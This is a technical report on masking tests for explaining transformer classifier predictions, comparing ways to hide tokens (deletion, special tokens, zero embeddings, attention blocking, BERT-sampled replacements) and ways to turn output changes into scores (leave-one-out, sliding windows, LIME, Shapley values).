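# Full and partial masking as explanations of transformer predictions

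## What does a masking test ask of a transformer?

Analysts use masking tests to find out which parts of an input a neural network's prediction depended on. They hide part of the input, run the network again and compare the two outputs. If a classifier gives a film review a 95% chance of being positive, but only 40% once the word "loved" is hidden, its prediction depended heavily on that word. Researchers turn such differences into an attribution, a score for each word or passage that is meant to measure how much it contributed to one prediction.

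This report covers masking tests on transformers, the design behind current language models. The simplest case is a text classifier, which picks one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative. Researchers also run masking tests on models that classify DNA, summarize documents or answer questions.

### From text to a label

A transformer works on tokens, and a token can be a word, a piece of a word or, in DNA models, a short run of bases. BERT, the Google language model that much of this research uses, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. The model looks up an embedding for each token, which is a list of numbers (768 in the original BERT). Training gives similar embeddings to tokens with similar uses. The model then adds numbers that encode the token's position. Without these position numbers, "Anna thanked Omar" and "Omar thanked Anna" would be the same input.

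Next come the layers, 12 of them in the original BERT. In each layer a step called attention updates every token's vector with information from the other tokens. The network computes three vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of all tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the values. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Masked Language Models*, a textbook chapter, write this as

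$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens, $d_k$ is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. BERT is an encoder, which means that each position can draw on every other position, before or after it. In models that write text from left to right, a position can draw only on itself and what came earlier.

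Attention complicates any masking test. In "Anna and Omar loved the film", the vector at "film" contains information from "loved" after a single layer. If the analyst hides "loved", the vectors at all the other positions change too, so the test never removes only that word's contribution.

The model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, a long first round of training on unlabelled text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, used a fill-in-the-blank exercise on books and English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced 80% of those with a special mask token and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. They then trained the model to predict the original tokens from the surrounding text. Pretrained knowledge is the information stored in the weights after this stage, as distinct from the information in the current input.

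Developers then fine-tune the model for one task by adding a small output layer and training the whole network further on labelled examples. Mask tokens do not normally occur at this stage, a mismatch with pre-training that Devlin and colleagues noted and that the 10% rules should reduce. The mismatch also matters for explanation, because an analyst who puts mask tokens into a fine-tuned classifier is using an input that its fine-tuning examples never contained.

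An encoder produces one vector per token, but a classifier needs one vector for the whole text. There are two usual ways to get it. The first, used in BERT, is to put a special classification token (CLS) at the start of every input and pass only the final vector at that position to the output layer. This is still common. For example, *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs* (2026), a paper on sentiment towards particular features of a product or service, uses ModernBERT-large, a newer encoder with 395 million parameters. The paper computes probabilities for five sentiment classes as $\text{softmax}(W h_{CLS} + b)$, where $h_{CLS}$ is the final CLS vector and $W$ and $b$ are the weights of the output layer.

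The alternative is mean pooling, which averages the final vectors of all tokens:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t m_t h_t}{\sum_t m_t}$$

Here $h_t$ is the final vector at position $t$, and $m_t$ is 1 for a real token and 0 for padding added to short inputs. *The Hidden States Cookbook* (Bogachov, Letov and Zhao, 2026) lists other options, including the last token's vector and a weighted average with learned weights.

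The effect of masking depends on whether a classifier uses a CLS token or mean pooling. With a CLS token, a word can influence the label only through attention. Mean pooling also includes every token's final vector directly in the average, so a hidden token still contributes if it keeps its place in the sequence. Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *What You Read is What You Classify*, with a mean-pooling model that sorts DNA sequences into taxonomic groups. They had to apply their mask to the embeddings and again to the final vectors just before averaging. They report that a CLS classifier needs only the mask on the embeddings.

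### The counterfactual question

Every masking test is meant to show how the output would differ if the model had not received part of the input. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) found the same principle in 26 existing explanation methods, which differ in how they remove a feature, which model behavior they track and how they summarize the effect. The paper connects this principle to counterfactual reasoning about causes, in which people imagine that an event had not happened and consider whether the outcome still would have. The philosopher John Stuart Mill called a version of this the method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in only one circumstance.

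The two cases in a masking test usually differ in more than the missing word. A transformer needs some input, so the analyst can only supply a different one, either shorter or with something else in the gap. The change in output then reflects both the loss of the word and the effect of whatever took its place.

Masking tests for language models come from image recognition. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier located the object in a photograph or just used the surroundings. They moved a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball stayed visible, the top label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest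 feature in one of the network's upper layers responded to lettering on the car, but covering the wheel affected the label most. Strong activity inside a network is therefore not a reliable guide to what changes the output.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, did the same for language, a year before the transformer appeared. They erased input words, single dimensions of word vectors and hidden units inside the network. Their measure starts from $S(e,c) = -\log P(c)$, where $P(c)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label $c$ of example $e$. $S$ is near zero when the network is confidently right and grows as it goes wrong. The importance of an erased item $d$ is the relative change in $S$, averaged over a set of examples $E$:

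$$I(d) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\frac{S(e,c,\neg d) - S(e,c)}{S(e,c)}$$

The symbol $\neg d$ means "with $d$ erased". The published formula reverses the two terms in the numerator, but the scores in the paper fit the order given here. If erasing a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.3, $S$ rises from about 0.105 to 1.204 and the word scores about 10.4. If erasing it raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.9, the word scores about −0.91.

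Scores cannot fall below −1 but have no upper limit, and they become very large when the network was nearly certain to begin with. "Masterpiece" scored 104 in one of the sentiment models, partly because of the word itself and partly because the $S$ in the denominator was small.

Negative scores helped find errors. For example, erasing "bonehead" from the strongly positive line "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" moved the model towards the right label. Li and colleagues also trained a second model to search for the smallest set of words whose removal flips the label, since trying every combination takes far too long.

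Another of their experiments shows that such erasure tests can correctly identify what a trained network depends on without showing what the task requires. In one set of 50-dimensional word vectors, a single dimension dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained, another dimension became dominant, and removing both and retraining did not hurt performance.

The basic procedure has hardly changed. Interpreto's *Occlusion*, a tool in a library for explaining transformers, masks, deletes or replaces chosen tokens or spans and compares the outputs. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, describes the usual method of running the model on the full input, running it again without one token, and subtracting the second probability from the first to get a leave-one-out score. Scoring every token in a 200-token text takes 201 runs.

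### Four kinds of masking

Take "Anna and Omar loved the film" and a classifier that labels it positive. Black squares stand for hidden tokens.

| Kind | What the analyst hides | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full masking | Every content token | ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ |
| Whole-source masking | All of one kind of information, here the names | ■ and ■ loved the film |
| Partial masking | Some content tokens, here one | Anna and Omar ■ the film |
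| Graded masking | Part of a token's strength, here by multiplying the embedding of "loved" by 0.25 | All six words, with "loved" weakened |

Full masking leaves only the special tokens and the length of the text, so the output shows what the model predicts without any information from the words. Whole-source masking hides everything of one kind, such as every name, so the model can't infer the hidden names from others left in the text. On a sentence this short, it can look like partial masking. In question answering, the analyst might hide the entire document and keep the question.

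Graded masking is possible because an embedding is a list of numbers, which can be multiplied by a fraction such as 0.25. Berman and colleagues argue, using "apple" as an example, that the shortened vector still points in the direction of "apple", not "orange", so its meaning should survive while its influence shrinks. That is a reasonable expectation, but the later layers are not linear, so scaling a vector to a quarter of its length need not reduce its influence to a quarter.

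Authors do not agree on these names. *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a classifier rated 84.1% of court cases harmless to privacy after "full masking", up from 25.2%. "Full" there means that all the annotated personal identifiers were masked while the rest of each case stayed in place, which makes this whole-source masking.

"Partial" is just as ambiguous. *Beyond Masked and Unmasked* (Chao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a single token in a state between hidden and visible, in a method for generating text. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) weakens tokens by setting randomly chosen numbers in each embedding to zero, in proportions that depend on the token's importance score. Unlike multiplication by 0.25, this can change the vector's direction. Anyone comparing two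 masking results therefore has to check what the researchers hid and how completely.

Masking can also mean blocking attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, sets the scores of forbidden connections to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives them zero weight. The paper uses this to stop a text-writing model from using later words, but an analyst can hide a token the same way.

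Masking tests are probably most often confused with pretraining, since "Anna and Omar ■ the film" could come from either. In pretraining, the model tries to recover the missing word, and its weights change according to the error. In a masking test, the weights stay fixed and the model doesn't have to recover the word. The analyst looks at what happens to the label "positive" when the word is masked.

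### Reliance and plausibility

Here, a prediction relies on a word if hiding the word changes the output, whether or not the word looks relevant to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its prediction. They warn that a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may be worse off with a convincing but unfaithful explanation than with none.

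People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with an explanation does not establish its faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would not show what the model had used.

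Suppose the film classifier learned from reviews that were nearly always positive when they mentioned Omar. A faithful attribution for "Anna and Omar loved the film" would then give "Omar" a high score. Most readers would prefer an attribution that marked only "loved", even though it would describe the model less accurately. Similarly, high scores on five unconnected words are harder to read than one highlighted phrase, but the classifier may depend on those five words.

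## What can take the place of a hidden token?

If the film classifier depends on "Omar", hiding "Omar" should change its output. There are at least seven ways to hide a word, and they differ in what the model then computes and how much it can still infer about the missing word.

### Deletion, special tokens and zeros

The simplest option is to delete the token, so that "Anna and Omar loved the film" becomes "Anna and Omar the film". Nothing marks the gap, and every later token moves up a place, so "film" gets the position numbers of a fifth token instead of a sixth. The output may change because of this shift, or because the sentence is no longer grammatical.

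Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, illustrate the grammar problem with a hypothetical sentiment classifier that labels all ungrammatical text negative. It correctly labels "It's a masterpiece." positive, but labels "It's a ." negative. In a positive review, many words would get high scores only because deleting them makes the sentence ungrammatical. In a negative review, even the harshest words would score about zero, because the label would stay negative without them.

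Replacing a hidden token with a special token preserves the input's length and the positions of the other tokens. BERT's vocabulary includes the mask token used in pretraining, the padding token that fills up short inputs, and a token for words the vocabulary cannot represent. Each of these indicates where something is missing. The number of special tokens can also be a clue, because three in a row may stand for one rare word that the tokenizer split into three pieces.

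Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, ruled out the mask token because it never appears in a classifier's own training. For comparison, they used the padding token and called this "zero erasure", since padding is number zero in BERT's vocabulary list. The name is misleading, because the padding token has an embedding like any other token. Padding also never appears in the middle of a sentence during the classifier's training. Software normally stops other tokens from attending to padding, so if the analyst swaps in a padding token without setting the software to ignore it, the other tokens attend to a vector that was hidden from them throughout training.

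The effect can be large even for a trivial token. One of Kim and colleagues' classifiers gave "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered the probability to 0.890, though nobody would say the comma made the review positive.

A true zero embedding replaces every number in the word's embedding with zero. BERT then adds the position embedding, so the first layer receives a vector for a position without a word. Even in a model that adds nothing to the zeros, the token can still receive attention. If the network computes keys without adding a constant, a zero embedding has a zero key, which gives a score of 0 with every query. The softmax turns that score into a positive weight. Next to two tokens with scores of 1 and −1, for example, the zeroed token receives about 24% of the attention. The first layer also adds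 information from neighbouring tokens to the zeroed position, so it no longer holds zeros afterwards.

### Changing the attention instead of the input

The analyst can also leave the text as it is and cut the connections to one token. Suppose in some layer "film" gives 50% of its attention to "loved", 30% to "Omar" and 20% to itself. If the analyst blocks "loved", the remaining weights must still add up to 100%, so "Omar" gets 60% and "film" 40%.

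The block has to cover every layer. If it starts at the second, information from "loved" has already reached the other tokens in the first. When the classifier uses only the CLS vector, blocking a token in every layer is close to deleting it, except that later tokens keep their positions, so the model can still detect a gap in the position numbers. With mean pooling, the analyst must also leave the blocked token's final vector out of the average, as Berman and colleagues did for their DNA model.

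AtMan, a method for large language models, also changes attention scores before the softmax. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared it with other methods on 350 questions about short passages, using Llama 3.1-8B, and measured how highly each method ranked the tokens of the correct answer. AtMan scored 0.315, compared with 0.113 for random scores and 0.601 for the paper's own method, which looks for tokens that receive strong attention in layer after layer. This is weak evidence about blocking in general, because Lan and colleagues had to adapt AtMan's code to this model and because changing an attention score is not necessarily the same as blocking attention.

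*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) uses a subtler intervention called value zeroing, which sets only the hidden token's value to zero and keeps its query and key. In the example above, "film" still gives 50% of its attention to "loved" but receives nothing from it, and the weights on "Omar" and "film" stay at 30% and 20%. The paper argues against changing the input because a different token also has a different query and key, which alters the whole pattern of attention that the analyst wanted to study.

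Its score for the influence of token $j$ on token $i$ in one layer is a cosine distance:

$$C_{i,j} = 1 - \cos\left(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j},\ \tilde{x}_i\right)$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ is the layer's normal output at position $i$ and $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$ is the output with the value of $j$ set to zero. The paper tested this on sentences such as "Jeffrey has not passed these museums". With "these" masked, only "museums" shows that the missing word is "these" and not "this". Value zeroing gave such decisive words more weight than the other measures of mixing between tokens did, at every layer. Raw attention weights did worse than random numbers.

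These scores describe vectors inside the network, not the predicted label. They also cover one layer at a time, and by the second layer the other tokens already contain information about the hidden one. An analyst could zero the hidden token's values in every layer and then read off the label, but some information would still leak, because the hidden token's key draws attention away from the other tokens by an amount that depends on which token is hidden.

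### Likely replacements

Another way to avoid broken sentences is to put real words in the gap. The analyst can replace "loved" with "liked", "hated", "watched" and so on, and average the classifier's outputs. Kim and colleagues call this input marginalization, and they use BERT to decide how much each word should count:

$$p(y_c \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{\tilde{x}_i \in V} p(y_c \mid \tilde{x}_i, x_{-i})\; p(\tilde{x}_i \mid x_{-i})$$

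Here $y_c$ is the label, $x_{-i}$ is the text without its $i$-th token, and $\tilde{x}_i$ is a candidate from the vocabulary $V$. The first factor on the right is the classifier's output with the candidate in the gap. The second is the probability BERT assigns to the candidate with a mask token in the gap. The method still uses the mask token, but only BERT receives it, and BERT was pretrained with it.

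The original word's score is the drop in log-odds, $\log_2\frac{p}{1-p}$, when the classifier's prediction is averaged over candidate replacements. Running every candidate would take more than 30,000 runs of the classifier per token, so Kim and colleagues keep only those with a probability above 0.00001 and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. Hiding two tokens together requires averaging over pairs of candidates, which multiplies the number of runs.

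For the comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun.", the average probability was 0.978, almost the original 0.979. Putting "not" there would have cut the probability to 0.457, but BERT gave "not" such a low probability that it hardly affected the average. On the log-odds scale, the comma scores about 0.07 with this method and about 2.5 with the padding token.

Harbecke and Alt published the same idea in the same year. They draw 100 replacements per token from BERT and subtract plain probabilities instead of log-odds. They also propose a second measure, the standard deviation of the classifier's output across the replacements:

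$$s_i = \sqrt{\sum_{\tilde{x}_i} p_{LM}(\tilde{x}_i \mid x_{-i})\left(f_c(x_{-i}, \tilde{x}_i) - \mu\right)^2}$$

where $p_{LM}$ is BERT's probability for the replacement, $f_c$ is the classifier's output for label $c$, and $\mu$ is the average output. The original word does not appear in this formula. The measure shows how much the label depends on what stands in that position, whatever the text in fact has there.

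One of their examples is the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". Of the seven methods they compared, only their two gave "forced" a high score. With BERT's most frequent replacement, "familiar", the classifier still predicted a negative label with certainty. But BERT also produced "warm", "nice" and "beautiful", and "warm" reduced the probability of a negative label to 0.0007. "Forced" scored highly because BERT often replaced it with praise. Simply deleting the word adds no praise, and the rest of the review is enough for a negative label.

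Harbecke and Alt also compared their scores with those from deletion. The average correlation within a sentence was 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for classifying film reviews and 0.25 for judging grammatical correctness. The low correlation for grammatical correctness makes sense, because deleting a word often makes a correct sentence incorrect, while BERT tends to replace it with one that fits. Even 0.60 is low for two methods that are supposed to measure the same thing.

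### Why predictable words score near zero

Kim and colleagues tested their method on 700 film reviews. They replaced the highest-scoring words one after another, up to 20% of the text, and recorded how fast the classifier's probability fell. A lower average means that the highest-scoring words were more important. The average was 0.497 with marginalization, 0.517 with the unknown-word token and 0.528 with padding.

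*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) reproduced marginalization's win but found a problem with it. The test used BERT to replace words, just as marginalization does. When the test deleted the words instead, plain deletion came first with 0.424 and marginalization came last with 0.473.

For a less circular comparison, they removed the highest-scoring 10% of words from all the reviews and trained new classifiers on the rest. If the scores are better, the removed words should be more useful and the new classifiers less accurate. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6% with scores from deletion and to 76.2% with scores from marginalization, but only to 89.2% when random words were removed. With 20% or 30% of the words removed, the two methods did not differ significantly. Both methods found important words, but the extra computation for marginalization brought no visible benefit.

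Pham and colleagues also replaced the weights of the classifier's output layer with random numbers. This removes the classifier's ability to do the task, so a faithful explanation should change a great deal. On film reviews, 71% of deletion scores changed sign, compared with 62% of marginalization scores. That gap is modest, but the marginalization scores of some words hardly changed. In a sentence about people who "prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", the scores of "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero through three randomizations.

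A little algebra shows why. Let $q$ be the probability that BERT gives to the original word, $f(x)$ the classifier's output on the full text, and $\bar{f}$ its average output over all the other candidates, weighted by their likelihood. The original word is itself one of the candidates, so the drop in probability is

$$f(x) - \left[q f(x) + (1-q)\bar{f}\right] = (1-q)\left(f(x) - \bar{f}\right)$$

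Both outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the drop cannot exceed $1-q$. BERT gave "hot" a probability of $q = 0.9997$, which limits the drop to 0.0003 for any classifier the analyst tests.

BERT's first guess matched the hidden word for 49% of tokens in film reviews and 65% in longer question-answering texts. In those cases, BERT gave the word an average probability of at least 0.81, from which Pham and colleagues derive a typical upper limit of 0.19 on the score.

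That limit applies to differences in probability, which Harbecke and Alt use. On Kim and colleagues' log-odds scale, a confident classifier's score can far exceed it. If $f(x)$ is 0.999, $q$ is 0.81 and every alternative would reduce the output to 0, the average is still 0.809, but the log-odds score is about 7.9. For "hot" the same calculation gives at most 0.38. So the zeros are inevitable only for words that BERT can guess with near certainty.

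Whether this is a flaw depends on what the analyst wants to know. Harbecke and Alt interpret their score as the value of the information a word adds. By that standard, "hot" should score zero, because "air balloons" already implies it. Pham and colleagues want to know which words the classifier uses, and it may well use "hot".

For that purpose, the score's dependence on two models is a serious drawback. A zero may mean that the classifier ignores the word or only that BERT could guess it, and the score alone does not show which. Analysts could at least report $q$ next to each score, since the method already computes it. Leaving the original word out of the average would remove the limit, but Pham and colleagues point out that the other candidates are then almost impossible in context. BERT's second choice after "hot" was "compressed", with a probability of 0.0001, so the analyst would again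 be testing the classifier on unnatural text.

They also doubt that a single deletion does much harm. Deleting one word lowered their classifiers' accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the task, while deleting about half the words lowered it by 16 to 26 points. However, accuracy changes only when predicted labels change. The comma that moved a probability from 0.979 to 0.890 would not affect accuracy, but it would distort an attribution.

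Replacements from BERT did help when many words were missing. LIME hides random subsets of words, about half the text each time, and estimates each word's influence from the results. Filling the gaps with BERT's top guesses consistently improved LIME's scores in the retraining tests, but it did not make LIME's estimates agree better with the words that people had marked as important. Realistic replacements therefore seem most useful when partial masking hides many words, which is also when averaging over all likely combinations takes too much computation.

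### When does a mask token mean "no information"?

A special token could avoid both the second model and the broken sentence if the model had learned to treat it as a gap. BERT learned something like this in pretraining, but mask tokens made up only about 12% of a typical text. An input with half its words masked was therefore unusual for BERT, and one with nothing but mask tokens even more so. Fine-tuning also didn't teach the classifier to give a neutral label when words are missing. The resulting shifts in prediction can be large enough to need correction.

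Diffusion language models are trained much more heavily on masked text. They generate text by starting from mask tokens and filling them in, several at a time. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model from the company Guide Labs. Madsen and colleagues divided each training text into blocks, drew a random masking rate between 0 and 100% for each block, masked its tokens at that rate and trained the model to predict the originals. The training blocks therefore ranged from intact to completely masked. The paper describes the model's mask token as a learned representation of "no information at this position".

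The paper uses the mask token as the starting point for Integrated Gradients, a method that moves each embedding in small steps from a starting point to its actual value and adds up how strongly the output reacts along the way. Only the two ends of this path are states on which the model was trained, although the paper says the whole path is. During training, Steerling-8B received either a mask token or a real one, never a blend, so the steps in between are as unfamiliar to it as a graded mask is to BERT.

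Even with a well-trained mask token, the model can still infer something about the hidden word from its context. An ideal model trained with such a token would respond to a gap with the average of its predictions for all the words that could fill it, weighted by how likely each word is. Input marginalization computes the same average but takes the likelihoods from a separate BERT. With the ideal model, "hot" in "hot air balloons" would still get a low score, but the score would reflect the tested model's own expectations.

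Most large language models are autoregressive, which means they learn to predict the next token from the earlier ones. This training normally involves no mask tokens. Madsen and colleagues conclude that such models have not learned to represent a missing token, and that zero embeddings and padding tokens are unfamiliar inputs whose effect is weak evidence about the effect of missing information.

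Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, take the opposite view. They maintain that a mask token removes a word's meaning without creating unnatural input. They masked words in 50 open models, but these models have no mask token like BERT's, so the study used whatever token was available, such as the unknown-word token for the Mistral models and a reserved token for Llama 3. In 24 of the 50 models, the mask was a padding token that normally marks the end of a text, not a missing word.

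Madsen and colleagues have the better argument, because a model can only treat a token as "nothing here" if it was trained to. The problem is more serious for comparisons between models than for Qin and colleagues' comparison of two prompt formats within one model, where both formats contain the same stand-in. Even within the Qwen3 series, the 4-billion-parameter model got the end-of-text token and the 8-billion-parameter model got a padding token meant for images, so part of any difference between the two could come from the choice of token.

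### What each replacement measures

| Replacement | What the change in output measures |
| --- | --- |
| Deletion | The effect of a shorter text in which the later words have moved up |
| Mask, padding, unknown-word or end-of-text token | The effect of having the word instead of that token, which is close to absence only if training gave the token that meaning |
| Zero embedding | The effect of the word's embedding compared with a vector of zeros, which training may never have produced |
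| Blocked attention in all layers | The effect of cutting the other tokens off from the word while its place stays open |
| Zeroed values | The effect of the content that the word passes on, while it still attracts attention |
| Likely replacements | The effect of having this word instead of those that a language model expects |

Sometimes the practical situation determines which replacement to use. If a court publishes its cases with a redaction mark in place of each name, an analyst who wants to know how a classifier will handle them should use that mark, because the masked text is then a real input. An editor who is thinking of cutting a sentence should test the text with that sentence deleted. If an analyst only wants to know which words mattered, the situation doesn't favor any one replacement. On a short text, it is easy to repeat the test with a second kind of replacement, for example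 deletion and then likely words. If the two scores for a word differ, the replacement accounts for part of the result.

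## How do changes in the prediction become token scores?

Once the analyst has chosen a replacement for hidden tokens, a masking test produces a list of outputs, one for each version of the input. The analyst then needs a rule for turning these outputs into scores, and different rules can give very different scores for the same classifier. Consider an invented review, "Anna loved this wonderful film", in which either "loved" or "wonderful" is enough for a confident positive label:

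| Visible words | Probability of "positive" |
| --- | --- |
| All five | 0.98 |
| All except "loved" | 0.97 |
| All except "wonderful" | 0.97 |
| All except "loved" and "wonderful" | 0.55 |

Assume that hiding "Anna", "this" or "film" never changes the output.

### One token or one window at a time

Written as a formula, the leave-one-out score of token $i$ is

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i})$$

where $f$ is the model's output and $x_{-i}$ the text with token $i$ hidden. This takes $n+1$ runs for $n$ tokens. In the invented review, "loved" scores 0.01 and so does "wonderful", which suggests that neither word matters much. But hiding both lowers the probability by 0.43. This is called saturation: the evidence for the label is more than the classifier needs, so removing one piece has little effect.

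The score of 0.01 correctly describes the effect of hiding only "loved", but it becomes misleading when added to other such scores. *Framework for evaluating explainable AI in antimicrobial drug discovery* (Onawole, Blaskovich and Zuegg, 2026) adds scores this way for a convolutional network (not a transformer) that predicts from a molecule's text notation whether it inhibits the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. The paper replaces the token for each atom with padding, records the change in probability, and sums the changes to score larger fragments of the molecule. The same procedure would give the phrase "loved this wonderful" a score of 0.02, while hiding the whole phrase gives 0.43. Hiding the whole fragment is a safer way to measure what it contributes.

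Sliding-window occlusion hides several neighbouring tokens at once, as Zeiler and Fergus did with their grey square. The score of a window $p$ is

$$a_p = f(x) - f(x_{-p})$$

and a token's score can be the average over all windows that contain it. With windows of $w$ tokens that move one token at a time, this takes $n-w+2$ runs. A three-word window fits into the review in three places. Only the middle one covers both "loved" and "wonderful", so the windows score 0.01, 0.43 and 0.01. Averaging gives "loved" and "wonderful" 0.22 each, which is much better than 0.01. But "this" gets 0.15 just for standing between them. If the two words were ten words apart, no three-word window would cover both, and the saturation would remain.

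Clauses are often more natural units than fixed-length windows. In *COCKATIEL*, Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023) hid either single words or whole clauses to find which parts of a review activate a concept inside a sentiment classifier. They chose occlusion partly because it does not need a large sample of masks for every explanation.

### LIME fits a line to random masks

LIME does need such a sample. As Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe its default version for text, it works in four steps:

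1. For each sample, LIME draws a random number $s$ between 1 and $d$, the number of distinct words in the text.
2. It deletes $s$ randomly chosen words, including every repetition of them.
3. It runs the classifier on what is left and records the probability of the label.
4. It fits a linear formula that predicts this probability from which words are present.

The fit minimizes

$$\sum_{k} \pi_k\left(f(x_k) - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j z_{kj}\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

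Here $z_{kj}$ is 1 if word $j$ is present in sample $k$ and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the word's score, and the last term, which discourages large coefficients, hardly matters with the default 5,000 samples. The weight $\pi_k$ makes samples count more if they are closer to the original text:

$$\pi_k = \exp\left(-\frac{\left(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

With the default bandwidth of $\nu = 0.25$ and a text of 20 distinct words, a sample's weight is 0.995 if one word is missing, 0.50 if half are missing, and 0.0003 if all are missing.

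Many samples hide "loved" and "wonderful" together, so LIME detects the effect that leave-one-out misses. Under the default settings and with enough samples, the formulas give each of the two words about 0.15. "Anna", "this" and "film" have no effect, but they still get about 0.02 each because a linear model cannot exactly fit a rule of the form "either word is enough".

Deleting all copies of a word together also helps with a simpler kind of saturation. If a review contains "good" ten times, deleting one copy may not change the prediction, but LIME deletes all ten at once.

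Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME gives sensible scores for some simple models. One of their example models outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". LIME gave "food" the highest score, "about" and "everything" lower but still high scores, and the other words scores near zero.

They also found that the bandwidth can change the result, so a LIME score means little unless the bandwidth is reported with it. In one text, the score of "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. In the invented review, giving all samples equal weight would raise the scores of "loved" and "wonderful" from 0.15 to about 0.24.

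### The Shapley value averages over all orders

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Applied to text, it starts with every word hidden and reveals the words one by one in random order. A word's score is the average change in the output at the moment it appears:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

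where $N$ is the set of all $n$ tokens, $S$ is a set of tokens already visible, and $v(S)$ is the output when only those are visible. The fraction is the probability that exactly the tokens in $S$ come before token $i$.

In half of all orders, "loved" comes before "wonderful" and raises the probability from 0.55 to 0.97, a gain of 0.42. In the other half, it comes after "wonderful" and adds 0.01. Its Shapley value is the average of these two gains, 0.215, and "wonderful" gets the same. The remaining words get zero.

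The leave-one-out score is just one term of this sum, the one in which the word appears last. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of scoring methods, point out that occlusion ignores all other combinations for this reason. They also list the four conditions that only the Shapley value satisfies together:

- The scores add up to the output on the full input minus the baseline prediction.
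- Two tokens with the same effect in every combination get the same score.
- A token that never has an effect gets zero.
- If two models' outputs are added, so are their scores.

The second condition is why "loved" and "wonderful" share the credit equally. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) constructs pairs of features, either of which is enough for the same output, and treats equal credit as the right answer. This is a reasonable convention, but 0.215 is not the effect of any edit to the review. For an editor who wants to know whether deleting "loved" would change the label, the relevant number is 0.01.

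LIME's linear fit can also produce Shapley values. KernelSHAP uses the same kind of fit but gives a mask that leaves $k$ of $n$ tokens visible the weight

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

With 20 tokens, a mask that leaves one token visible has a weight of 0.05, and a mask that leaves ten visible has a weight of about 0.000001. Fitting the line to the model's predictions for all possible masks with these weights gives exact Shapley values, provided the line must match the model exactly on the unmasked and fully masked inputs.

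The four methods compare as follows:

| Method | "loved" and "wonderful", each | Other words | Runs for a 200-token text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | 0.01 | 0 | 201 |
| Three-word window | 0.22 | 0.15 for "this", 0.01 for the others | 199 |
| LIME, default settings | about 0.15 | about 0.02 each | 5,000 |
| Exact Shapley value | 0.215 | 0 | $2^{200}$, about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ |

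Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every possible combination of visible tokens, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible above about 20 tokens. The values are usually estimated instead by revealing tokens one at a time in randomly sampled orders. All orders share two runs, one with every token masked and one with every token visible. Each order of $n$ tokens adds $n-1$ runs, so 100 orders of a 200-token text take 19,902 runs in total. Quadrupling the number of orders halves the typical error.

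Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, took another shortcut to explain a classifier that predicts whether medical studies are methodologically rigorous. Their texts could be up to 512 tokens long. They used the partition explainer in the SHAP software library, which sorts tokens into nested groups and divides the credit between groups before dividing it within them. The resulting scores, called Owen values, approximate Shapley values but depend on how the software groups the tokens.

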